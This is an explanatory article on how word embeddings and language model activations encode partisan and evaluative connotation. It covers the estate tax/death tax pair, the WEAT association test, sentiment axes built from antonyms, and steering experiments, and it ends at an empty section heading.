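# Partisan and evaluative connotation in word embeddings and language model activations

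## Loaded words, and how language models represent words as vectors

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. The model represents each word as a list of numbers. Researchers can read these lists in many models, and they have found that the numbers reflect what a word refers to, whether people use it to praise or to condemn, and which political camp tends to use it.

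The clearest examples are political. The United States federal tax on the property that people leave when they die is called both the "estate tax" and the "death tax". The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, counted both names in the speeches of the House of Representatives in 2005. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A senior Republican staffer described training members to say "death tax", on the theory that an estate tax sounds like a problem for the wealthy and a death tax sounds like a problem for everyone. Immigration also has rival terms, such as the two in the title of Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*

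What a word or phrase refers to is its denotation. What it conveys beyond that, such as approval, disapproval or the political camp of the speaker, is its connotation. "Estate tax" and "death tax" have the same denotation and different connotations. (The immigration pair is a little looser, since a child without papers is no worker, but in political argument both phrases usually pick out the same people.)

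In 1892, Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it refers to, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "Evening star" and "morning star", an example quoted in Sider's *Frege on Sense and Reference*, have the same reference but different senses. Webson and colleagues build on this distinction, but it fits loaded words imperfectly. As Sander (2019) points out in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring*, Frege held that "cur" and "dog" share even their sense, and he called the remaining difference between them "colouring".

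### Approval and party

Researchers use the word "connotation" for two different properties. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), uses it for the emotions, opinions and evaluations that a word carries. "Replica" and "forgery" can describe the same painting, but "forgery" implies wrongdoing. Similarly, "naive" is more critical than "innocent". This is evaluative connotation, meaning whether a word presents something as good or bad. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues measured it by placing words on a few scales, one of which ran from unpleasant to pleasant. In one set of such ratings, "courageous" scores 8.0 for pleasantness and "heartbreak" scores 2.5.

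Webson and colleagues, by contrast, study partisan connotation. They define the connotation of a sentence as the party of the politician who spoke it or the political leaning of the outlet that published it, though they grant that connotation is broader than that.

The usual way to find partisan phrases is to count how often each party uses them. Gentzkow and Shapiro searched the two- and three-word phrases in the 2005 Congressional Record, the transcript of debates in Congress, for those that one party used much more than the other. They ranked phrases with a statistic that accounts for how common a phrase is, because a plain ratio would put a phrase that one Republican said once at the top of the list. In the published version of the study, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) used such phrases to measure how closely a newspaper's language resembles that of a Republican or a Democrat in Congress.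 Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, used a similar method and checked it against a million articles from 48 news outlets. The balance of partisan terms in an outlet correlated at 0.80 with its political rating from AllSides, a service that rates media bias, so the counts do reflect something that readers recognise as slant.

Partisan and evaluative connotations often occur together. "Death tax", for example, is both a Republican phrase and an unflattering one. But a word or phrase can have one without the other. Practically everyone thinks cancer is bad, but the word isn't associated with any party. "Fiscal year", one of Rozado's examples of common Republican terms, neither praises nor condemns anything. "Socialism" is a term of praise for some people and of abuse for others, so a single good-or-bad score for it would average their opposing judgments.

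"Fiscal year" also shows a weakness of counting phrases. A party's favourite phrases reflect which subjects it talks about as well as how it names them. Democrats say "gun violence" more often and Republicans say "balanced budget" more often, but these phrases name different subjects. Matched pairs such as "estate tax" and "death tax" avoid this problem because both phrases name the same thing. Most lists of partisan language don't hold the subject fixed, so researchers who use them to measure slant can mistake a difference in topic for a difference in slant.

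### How slant gets into a word embedding

A word embedding is a fixed list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. It typically has between 50 and 1,000 numbers, which a training procedure learns from text. The procedure relies on the distributional hypothesis, which linguists put forward in the 1950s, that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with "ongchoi". Someone who has never seen the word can guess that it is a leafy green if they find it in sentences about garlic, rice and salty sauces where "spinach" would also fit.

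The best-known procedure, word2vec, works roughly like this. It starts by giving every word a random vector. Then it goes through a large body of text one word at a time. Say it has reached "apricot", and "jam" stands nearby. The procedure shifts the numbers so that the vectors for "apricot" and "jam" match slightly better. It also draws a few words at random from the vocabulary, perhaps "aardvark" and "seven", and shifts their vectors so that they match "apricot" slightly worse. The match between a word w and a possible neighbour c is their dot product, written w · c: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The procedure turns this into a probability that c really is a neighbour of w,

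P(neighbour) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · c)),

and training pushes the probability up for real neighbours and down for random ones. (Strictly, each word gets two vectors, one for its role as the target and one for its role as a neighbour. Users commonly add them together or throw the second away.) After enough text, words that keep the same company have similar vectors.

The procedure computes vectors only from how words are used, without party labels, but the vectors can still reflect partisan slant. Suppose that speakers who say "death tax" also tend to say "job creators" and "government spending" nearby, and that speakers who say "estate tax" do so less. The two phrases then have somewhat different neighbours, so the procedure gives them somewhat different vectors.

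Webson and colleagues found partisan connotation in ordinary word2vec vectors. They trained the vectors on political news, treating phrases such as "death tax" as single words, and looked at the nearest neighbours of "government-run healthcare" and "economic stimulus". The neighbours grouped by party about as strongly as by policy. The researchers warn that a search system built on such vectors could match "taxpayer-funded healthcare" with articles about "totalitarian" and "horror stories" at least as readily as with articles about "affordable healthcare".

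How much partisan connotation a word's vector picks up depends partly on the window size, which is the number of words on each side that the training procedure counts as neighbours, usually between one and ten. With a window of two, the nearest words to "Hogwarts" are other fictional schools, while with a window of five they are "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy". Wider windows favour words used in the same discussions over words that could replace each other, so they should also pick up more of the associations between words that a political camp uses together.

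### Cosine similarity and projection

To say that two vectors are "near" each other one needs a measure. The dot product alone will not do, because it favours long vectors, and frequent words tend to have those. The standard fix is to divide by the lengths:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Here |v| is the length of v, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result, cosine similarity, is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

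Projection answers a different question: how far along some chosen direction does a vector lie? If a is the direction, also called an axis, then

projection of v onto a = (v · a) / |a|.

A toy example with two numbers per phrase shows how the measures differ. The first number measures how much a phrase has to do with taxes, and the second runs from Democratic usage (negative) to Republican usage (positive). Suppose "death tax" is at (4, 1) and "estate tax" is at (4, −1). Their dot product is 4 × 4 + 1 × (−1) = 15, and each vector has length √17, so their cosine similarity is 15/17, or about 0.88, which makes them close to synonyms by that measure. But their projections onto the partisan axis a = (0, 2), which has length 2, have opposite signs, with 2/2 = 1 for "death tax" and −2/2 = −1 for "estate tax".

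Real vectors show a similar pattern. "Estate tax" and "death tax" have a cosine similarity of 0.89 in the embeddings that Webson and colleagues trained on congressional speeches about particular bills, and 0.93 in those trained on partisan news. The vectors mostly reflect the shared subject, so any slant must be in the small remainder. Webson and colleagues then trained a network designed to separate reference from slant.

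Unlike in the toy example, individual numbers in a real embedding have no clear meaning, so no coordinate is labeled "party". Researchers have to construct the axis, for instance from lists of words that they take to mark its two ends. The result depends on those lists and on the text. "Undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" have a cosine of 0.81 in the vectors trained on about 380,000 sentences from speeches about particular bills, and 0.95 in vectors trained on a larger set of 5.7 million sentences of congressional speech. Even two runs of word2vec on identical text can differ, because the starting vectors are random. A single cosine from one set of embeddings is therefore weak evidence, and Jurafsky and Martin recommend training several times on resampled documents and averaging.

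### Vectors that depend on context

A word embedding gives "radical" the same vector in a chemistry lesson and in an attack advertisement. Modern language models start from such embeddings and then revise them based on the text. An activation is the vector a model computes at a given point while processing a particular text. In a sentence about walking along a pond, the activation at "bank" can reflect the pond, whereas the fixed embedding represents both riverbanks and lenders. The activation at "socialism" can likewise differ between a supporter's speech and an opponent's. Typical chatbot models process text from left to right, so an activation reflects only the words up to that point.

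A transformer, the common design for language models, revises the vectors in a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin. Each layer takes the current vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), computes an update from it and adds that update to the vector. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in context. For each token, a head scores how relevant the earlier tokens are, takes a weighted average of information from them and adds the result to the token's vector. A layer has several heads working in parallel, each with its own learned numbers, so different heads can pick up different relations between words.

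Activations are richer than embeddings but harder to interpret. A researcher who wants the "vector for socialism" must first choose a text and a layer, and perhaps a head. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, argues that fixed embeddings are still the more transparent way to measure meaning, even though they combine a word's different senses in one vector. Activations separate the senses, but they mix meaning with grammar, word frequency and punctuation, which can distort both cosines and directions. A direction that seems to separate left from right in a model's activations might partly reflect differences in writing style.

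### Base models and aligned models

Models also differ in how far their training has gone. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. This teaches it grammar and many facts. It also teaches it associations, such as the one between "professor" and "he", as the 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook notes. Base models tend not to follow instructions, so companies seldom use them in public products.

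An aligned model is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions and behave as its developers want. Developers typically show it examples of good answers, then adjust it using people's or other models' judgements of its responses. This training starts from the base model's parameters, which are the numbers it has already learned. A model can have from under a billion to trillions of parameters, and the count is often part of its name, as in Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion. Reading a model's activations requires access to its parameters, so outside researchers mostly study open models, usually small ones that they can afford to run.

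Alignment training can teach a model to write about the estate tax in terms that neither party would object to. This is output neutrality, meaning that the wording and treatment of the sides favour none of them, judged from the text alone. There is no particular reason to expect the activations to be neutral too. The model learned from partisan text, and if it could not tell who says "death tax", it would be worse at predicting what comes next and at understanding a user who says it. A partisan direction in the activations might therefore reflect ordinary knowledge of how people talk, or it might affect answers in ways that are hard to spot in any one reply, such as which facts the model mentions. Researchers try to tell these possibilities apart with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off the activations, and with steering, which changes the activations to see whether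 the output changes too.

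## Association: what embedding association tests measure

Before researchers began to probe and steer activations, they looked for bias in word embeddings by comparing how close words are to one another. In this work, a word is associated with pleasantness if its vector is closer, usually by cosine similarity, to the vectors of pleasant words than to those of unpleasant words. The comparison is necessary because a single cosine of, say, 0.2 between "tulip" and "love" could be high or low, depending on how close "tulip" is to other words.

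The best-known measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues published in 1998. Participants in Greenwald's test sort words as fast as they can with two keys. Most are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share one with unpleasant words than when the pairings are reversed. Psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign that people link flowers with pleasantness. The WEAT uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time.

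### How the test works

A researcher chooses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

A positive score means that w lies closer to A than to B. The effect size then compares the two target sets:

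d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Researchers use a permutation test to check whether the gap between the sets could be due to chance. They pool the target words, split them in half in every possible way, and recompute the gap for each split. The p-value is the share of splits that give a gap at least as large as the original.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose X contains "replica" and "estate tax", and Y contains "forgery" and "death tax". The pleasantness scores are 0.10 for "replica", 0.06 for "estate tax", −0.02 for "death tax" and −0.06 for "forgery". The averages are 0.08 for X and −0.04 for Y, so the gap is 0.12. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.073 (using the sample formula, which divides by the number of scores minus one). The effect size is therefore 0.12/0.073, or about 1.6, which is large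 by psychologists' conventional threshold of 0.8.

But there are only six ways to divide four terms into an X pair and a Y pair, and their gaps are 0.12, 0.04, 0, 0, −0.04 and −0.12. Only the real division gives a gap as large as 0.12, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, which is the lowest possible with four terms. This is very weak evidence despite the large effect size. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) warns that a large effect in a permutation test is not necessarily significant. The lowest possible p-value is 0.05 with three terms on each side and 1/70, or about 0.014, with four. A handful of matched political phrases is therefore close to the minimum the test needs to show a significant result.

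The effect size measures how far apart the two sets are relative to the scatter of the scores, so it doesn't show the absolute size of the gap either. If all four scores were ten times smaller, the gap would be only 0.012, but the effect size would still be 1.6. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the same paper, notes that the effect size can't exceed 2. This is because a larger gap also increases the standard deviation in the denominator.

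### Flowers, names and occupations

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe, a fixed word embedding with 300 numbers per word, pretrained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They ran ten tests using word lists from published psychological studies, and all ten results were in the direction expected from the human studies. Six of the tests are below.

| Target sets | Attribute sets | Effect size in people | Effect size in GloVe | p-value in GloVe |
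|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ |
| Mathematics, arts | Male terms, female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | 10⁻² |

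The two columns of effect sizes are not comparable, because the variation comes from people's reaction times in the human test and from differences between words in the WEAT, where Caliskan and colleagues treat words as the "subjects". So the 1.81 for career and family does not mean that the gender association in GloVe is more than twice as strong as the public's.

The result on names drew the most attention, partly because of an earlier field experiment. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. Caliskan and colleagues tested the names from that experiment and found that the European American ones were closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 on two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. This is consistent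 with employers having absorbed the same associations, but it doesn't show that the associations caused their decisions.

Other associations reflect facts about the world. Caliskan and colleagues used a related method to score 50 occupations by their closeness to female words, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. An embedding in which "nurse" is closer than "engineer" to "she" therefore contains information about the labour market.

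### From word embeddings to activations

Activations depend on context, so researchers have to put each word in some text before they can run the WEAT on them. At first they used bland sentences. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) introduced a sentence version of the WEAT, which applies the same formulas to vectors for whole sentences, using templates such as "This is" followed by the word. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* replaced cosines with the probabilities that BERT, a Google model from 2018, assigns to words in short sentences.

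These bland sentences don't show how much a real context changes the result. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) measured this in *VAST*, using the 12-layer version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 124 million parameters. They scored 399 words for pleasantness by their cosines with the WEAT's attribute words and correlated the scores with people's ratings. They did this with each word in a bland sentence, a random sentence from Reddit, a sentence that matched the word's tone, and one that clashed with it, such as a pleasant word after "It is very unpleasant to think of".

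In layer 8, the correlation was nearly the same for bland, random and clashing sentences. By layer 11, it was 0.76 for bland sentences but 0.55 for clashing ones, which means the activation at a word partly reflected the tone of the words around it.

In the last layer, the correlation fell to 0.32 even for bland sentences because eight of the 768 numbers in each vector made up more than 80% of its length and so dominated every cosine. These numbers seemed to help GPT-2 predict the next word and had little to do with the meaning of the current one. When Wolfe and Caliskan removed the eight directions along which the vectors varied most, the correlation rose to 0.76, and eight of the ten WEATs showed stronger stereotypes than before. A weak score in a language model can therefore mean that cosine similarity is unsuitable for that layer. But researchers must choose how many directions to remove,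 and Wolfe and Caliskan report that this choice affects some effect sizes, especially for names.

Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (*Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, 2023) avoided the problem by projecting activations onto an axis. They trained a simple classifier to separate the activations of the WEAT's 25 pleasant words from those of its 25 unpleasant words, took the direction that best separated them, and measured how far other activations lay along it. In the last layer of GPT-Neo, a 2021 model with 1.3 billion parameters, scores from this axis correlated with human ratings at 0.81, compared with 0.56 for cosines.

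They also changed what they measured. They wrote 4,096 descriptions, such as "a young thin ... female person", one for each way of choosing a word from each of twelve opposing pairs, and read the activation at "person" in each description. The effect size for "affluent" over "destitute" is the average difference between descriptions containing "affluent" and otherwise identical ones containing "destitute", divided by the standard deviation. Across five models, the effect size averaged 0.60 for "cisgender" over "transgender", 0.48 for "affluent" over "destitute" and 0.42 for "heterosexual" over "homosexual".

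These numbers are smaller than those of the WEAT, but they aren't on the same scale because the standard deviation now includes the effects of eleven other attributes. The axis also worked poorly in one of the five models, RoBERTa, where its correlation with human ratings was only 0.48 in the last layer. Although the test uses thousands of descriptions, it represents each group with a single pair of words, and many people find "homosexual" clinical or hostile but not "gay". Some of the effect may therefore come from the connotation of the word instead of the people it refers to, and one pair per group is not enough to separate the two.

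A multilevel version of the test, published in 2024, addresses a flaw in the original WEAT. The effect size of 1.21 for young and old people's names means only that the young names lean further towards pleasant than the old ones do. Both sets could still be pleasant, or both unpleasant. Adding 0.30 to all four scores in the tax example, for instance, would make "forgery" and "death tax" pleasant too, but the effect size would stay at 1.6. The multilevel test reports the overall effect size, then a separate one for each target set, and then the average similarity of each target set to each attribute set, so readers can see whether the two sets lean in the same direction or in opposite ones.

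Most of this work is now historical, though social scientists still use fixed embeddings to study texts. For current language models, researchers more often train probes on activations, test them with steering, or give chat models association tests as prompts.

### The choice of words

Caliskan and colleagues borrowed their word lists from psychologists, which protects against picking words to get a desired result but doesn't make the lists suitable for every purpose. The pleasant words include "freedom", "family" and "diploma", and the unpleasant ones include "poverty", "jail" and "divorce". A phrase about welfare will probably lie near "poverty" whoever uses it and however kindly they mean it, so its score partly reflects its subject. Phrase counts have the same problem, and matched pairs help with both.

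In *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) measured how much bias scores depend on the choice of words. They tested a relative of the WEAT, rather than the WEAT itself. It builds a gender axis from pairs such as "man" and "woman" and averages how strongly supposedly neutral words align with it. They recomputed the score on many random samples from the word lists, using embeddings of several Reddit communities, and found that it varied a lot compared with the differences between communities. For example, the politics forum scored as more biased than the pictures forum, but that difference could easily be chance (p > 0.5). The programming forum scored higher than the politics forum, and that difference was unlikely to be chance. Scores also shrank as the number of dimensions grew, because arbitrary words have lower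 cosines in larger embeddings. This should affect the WEAT's effect size less, because its formula divides by the spread of the scores.

Other researchers have answered the objection by changing the lists. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) used much larger sets of emotional words from LIWC, a dictionary that psychologists use to analyse text. It again found European American names closer to positive words, but found no clear difference between male and female names. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) generated the tests automatically from the embedding, and crowdworkers' answers largely confirmed that the associations it found matched human stereotypes. So the names result does not depend on one list of 50 words. But these studies do little to support the exact value of any score, and a claim that one embedding is more slanted than another requires resampling like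 that of Mirzaev and colleagues.

### Small samples and missing controls

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) criticizes the WEAT's statistical method. The WEAT averages a target word's cosines with all the attribute words before testing, so the result doesn't reflect how much the individual cosines varied or how many there were. Plots of the individual cosines for lists about religion showed a messy pattern. The attributes nearest to "muslim" were mostly stereotypes of Muslims, but stereotypes of other religions were also closer than neutral words. The attributes nearest to "priest" were ordinary human ones.

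They proposed a model that uses every individual cosine, estimates each target word separately as well as the group as a whole, and gives a range of plausible values. They also added two control lists, one of neutral words and one of ordinary words about people. With the short lists that researchers usually use, they found that most differences between the groups of words were small and that there was usually no strong reason to claim systematic bias.

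One of their arguments is weaker than it looks. They simulated data with no bias, with eight words in each target set, and reported that about 38% of the samples had an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27. In that set-up, chance effect sizes should have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so values that extreme should occur only roughly 1% of the time. Their reanalysis also used word lists from a different bias measure, with 14 to 18 target words. The reanalysis gives good reason to distrust a result from a short list, but it doesn't overturn the results for flowers or names, which came from tests with 25 and 32 words in each target set.

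The missing controls seem to me the more serious problem for those larger tests.

Flower words lie close to one another in an embedding, as do insect words, because people write about each group in its own typical contexts. The two groups would therefore probably separate on many arbitrary comparisons, such as kitchen words against days of the week. The permutation test treats 25 flower words as independent evidence, although their vectors are correlated. Testing the same target words against neutral attributes would show how much separation to expect from this clustering alone.

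### Tracing an association to its documents

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) traced associations in an embedding to the training documents that produce them. They used influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates how a trained model would change without a given piece of its data, because retraining the embedding without each article in turn would take too much computation. To check the estimates, they deleted sets of documents, retrained the embedding and measured the change in effect size. The predicted and actual changes matched closely (r² of at least 0.985).

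The main test case was a GloVe embedding of New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007. In it, science words were closer to male terms and arts words to female terms, with an effect size of 1.14. Deleting the 0.07% of articles that contributed most to this association reversed it. Most of the influential articles affected the association in ways that made sense. For example, obituaries of male scientists strengthened it, and an article headlined "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" weakened it. Some influential articles contained only synonyms of the listed science or arts words, so counting which listed words occur together would have missed them.

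A few articles could matter so much because "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists, so a handful of texts could shift their vectors a long way and move the average. Deleting articles at random almost never made a significant difference. Partisan phrases are often rare too, so a small number of speeches or columns could determine where a phrase's vector lies.

Brunet and colleagues also found that the same word lists can give very different results in embeddings trained on different texts. In the New York Times, musical instruments were more strongly associated with pleasant words than weapons were, with an effect size of 1.32. In a small embedding of Simple English Wikipedia, the effect size was 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.21 between training runs, so there was no significant association.

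### Usage and attitude

If the test measures how people write, its scores should change with the text, and they do. It is harder to say what the scores imply about the writers' attitudes. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the WEAT mixes explicit bias, which people state openly, with the implicit bias that Greenwald's test is supposed to detect. For example, a column that calls insects disgusting and a story that merely mentions cockroaches in a filthy kitchen both bring insects closer to unpleasant words.

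The procedure also doesn't measure whether a writer endorses an association. An article that attacks the phrase "death tax" as propaganda still puts "death tax" next to "propaganda". A Long Island events guide that advertised an astronomy evening by a group called Woman in Science was one of the articles that strengthened the link between men and science in the New York Times embedding.

It makes even less sense to attribute the attitude to the embedding, which is a table of numbers fitted to word use. Caliskan and colleagues mostly avoid doing so. They use "bias" for any prior information, including that flowers are pleasant, and reserve "prejudiced" for actions by people or systems based on harmful stereotypes. A language model is a harder case because it acts, at least in the sense that it writes. But we can't tell from an association score alone whether the association affects the model's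 answers.

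## Evaluation: the axis from bad to good

The WEAT's association score for a single word can also be read as a projection onto an evaluative axis, a direction that runs from unfavourable to favourable. If every word vector is scaled to length 1, this axis is the average of the pleasant words' vectors minus the average of the unpleasant words' vectors. A word's score equals the dot product of its vector with the axis. Researchers who study language models now often build such axes from pairs of antonyms.

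### Building the axis from antonyms

Subtract the vector for "bad" from the vector for "good", and the result points from bad to good. But the two words differ in other ways too, such as how formal they are and which phrases they occur in, and a single subtraction includes all of those differences. So researchers repeat the subtraction with other pairs and take the average:

axis = (1/n) × [(good − bad) + (great − terrible) + ...]

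In this example, each word has two invented numbers, the first for favourability and the second for formality. "Good" is at (2, 1) and "bad" is at (−2, 2), so their difference is (4, −1). "Excellent" is at (3, 4) and "terrible" is at (−3, 3), so their difference is (6, 1). The average of these differences is (5, 0), which is pure favourability. If "replica" is at (0.5, 3) and "forgery" is at (−1.5, 3), their projections onto this axis are 0.5 and −1.5. With only the first pair, "replica" would score −0.24 and look slightly unfavourable just because it is a formal word.

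The average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, so the result is the same however the good and bad words are paired. Pairing still helps in choosing the words, because it encourages choosing opposites that share a subject. "Kind" and "cruel" both describe how someone treats others, so that subject mostly cancels when one is subtracted from the other, whereas the WEAT's pleasant and unpleasant lists differ partly in subject.

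### Sentiment directions in language models

Tests of whether language models have such an axis began with film reviews. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) took adjectives such as "incredible" and "horrible" from templated reviews and looked for the direction that separated the positive adjectives from the negative ones in the activations of GPT-2 small. They used five methods, ranging from the difference of averages to a trained classifier. The five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another and close to 0 with a random direction, so the result doesn't depend much on the method.

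Context also changes a word's position on the axis. In phrases such as "don't doubt it", the activation at "doubt" starts on the negative side and has usually moved to the positive side by layer 10. Some information about a clause's tone is stored at punctuation marks as well as at the loaded words. Ablating the direction in a Pythia model (one of a family of open models, here with at most 2.8 billion parameters) removed 76% of its above-chance accuracy at judging reviews, and nearly half of that loss came from the commas alone.

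The same structure appears in a much larger commercial model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues computed vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). The direction along which the vectors varied most accounted for 26% of their variance, and positions along it correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. The researchers didn't find this surprising, since even simple word embeddings would probably show it.

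One axis doesn't capture everything that separates praise from criticism. For *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 3,536 short texts about 221 events, such as a restaurant moving a reservation. Each event had a good and a bad outcome, told in various tones and for various readers. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference between good and bad versions pointed in almost the same direction for new events as for those used to find it (median cosines of 0.95 to 0.98). In individual pairs, though, this shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

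These results are compatible because averaging cancels what is specific to one event. Much of what remains after removing the shared direction is presumably specific in this way, but some of it depended on tone and audience, and the researchers could still tell a formal pair from a casual one better than chance. An axis score is therefore a good summary of what favourable texts have in common, but it doesn't capture well how any one text praises its subject.

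### Evaluation in human ratings

Psychologists had found a dominant good-to-bad dimension in people's ratings of concepts decades earlier. In *The Measurement of Meaning*, Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957) asked 100 students to rate 20 concepts, including "sin", "baby" and "tornado", on 50 scales between opposites, a method they called the semantic differential. Evaluation accounted for 34% of the total variance in the ratings and 69% of the variance their factors explained. This was partly because most of the scales came from the adjectives that students thought of first, and nearly half of the most common ones were evaluative. But later work with other words and scales kept finding the same dimension. Osgood and his colleagues also had trouble finding scales unrelated to evaluation. Students tended to rate heavy and rugged things as somewhat bad, though "large–small" was nearly neutral.

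Such ratings measure a word's connotation but leave out most of its denotation. As *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) points out, someone could know a word's scores on Osgood's main dimensions to three decimal places without knowing whether it is a noun or a verb.

### Comparing 32 axes with a survey

*The POLAR Framework* (2020) applied the semantic differential to word embeddings, using antonym pairs as the scales. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) tested the idea on language model activations. Their human data came from a survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the United States population, who rated 360 words on scales such as "beautiful–ugly" and "soft–hard". Each person rated only some of the words, and each word received about 24 ratings per scale. The analysis covered 32 scales.

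They studied two Llama models from Meta, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, and repeated the work on two Qwen models from Alibaba, with 1.7 billion and 32 billion. To get a vector for a word like "army", they gave the model four short prompts, such as a request to define the word, and averaged the activations over all tokens and prompts. They took the activations from a layer 30% of the way through the small Llama model and 50% of the way through the large one. To get each axis, they took the difference between the two words' vectors in each of ten pairs of antonyms and averaged the differences.

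The first comparison was between a word's projection onto an axis and people's average rating of it on the matching scale. In the Llama models, the correlations ran from just above 0.3 on the worst scale to above 0.8 on the best, and they were slightly higher in the small model. The Qwen results were similar. A correlation of 0.3 means the projections account for only about 9% of the variation in the ratings, which is too little to predict a single word's rating well. So the method can work well, but it needs checking for every scale.

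Kozlowski and Boutyline next compared the axes with one another. People who rate something as beautiful also tend to rate it as pleasant, so those two scales correlate in the survey. The cosines between the axes in the models closely followed these correlations.

They also measured how much the 32 axes overlapped as a group, using principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular line that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first three components accounted for more than 45% of the variance in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and more than 33% in the 70-billion one, compared with about 9% (3/32) if the axes were unrelated. The first component corresponded closely to good and bad in both the survey and the models. The second and third components matched the survey less well individually, though the three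 together spanned a similar space.

The overlap was smaller in the larger model, but it was still three to four times what unrelated axes would give. Part of the overlap may come from the antonyms. "Ugly" and "cruel" both express disapproval, so any axis that ends in them will point partly towards bad. English has few neutral words for being ugly or cruel, so this isn't exactly a flaw in the method.

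An earlier study, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline's *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), found much the same pattern in the token embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models, the fixed vectors that a model looks up before its first layer. With 301 words and 28 scales, correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and the first component was again evaluation in the versions with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Some of the mixing of approval with description is therefore present before the model processes any context.

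### How a push along one axis affects others

If two axes have a positive cosine, moving a word along one also moves it along the other. Suppose f and g are axes of length 1, and a researcher moves the vector w a distance s in the direction f. Its projection onto g changes by

s × cos(f, g).

Kozlowski and Boutyline set s to 0.33 times the length of w. For a vector of length 10 and two axes with a cosine of 0.3, the projection onto the second axis would rise by 3.3 × 0.3, or about 1.

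This follows from geometry alone and would hold for any vectors. The experiment tested whether the model's answers follow the geometry too. The researchers asked a model whether it associated a word such as "piano" more with "soft" or "hard", and recorded the probability of each answer. They then repeated the question while adding another axis, such as "beautiful–ugly", to the activations at "piano". They left the activations at other words unchanged, so that the added axis could affect the answer only through the representation of "piano".

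Steering along one axis changed the ratings on the other scales, and the direction and size of the change corresponded to the cosine between the axes. In the 2025 study, which altered the token embeddings, this spillover averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs of axes in the smallest Gemma model.

The effects were about ten times smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in the 3-billion one. Steering also had a much weaker effect on the scale it was meant to change, so the larger model's axes weren't necessarily more independent. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the larger model is harder to steer. They also steered the two models at different relative depths, which might explain some of the difference. Either way, the percentages from a small model are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a large one.

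Neither study shows what would happen in ordinary neutral prose, since the models only had to choose between two opposites. A model pushed to call a piano "soft" might still write the same encyclopedia entry about pianos. Two other studies come closer to everyday text, though neither used political text. In *Negative Before Positive* (2026), adding a "good news" direction raised a positive-tone score on 50 prompts with no emotional content, in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, kept the visible text identical and found that pushing the activations behind it toward good or bad still affected later choices in five of seven open models.

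### Descriptions that carry approval

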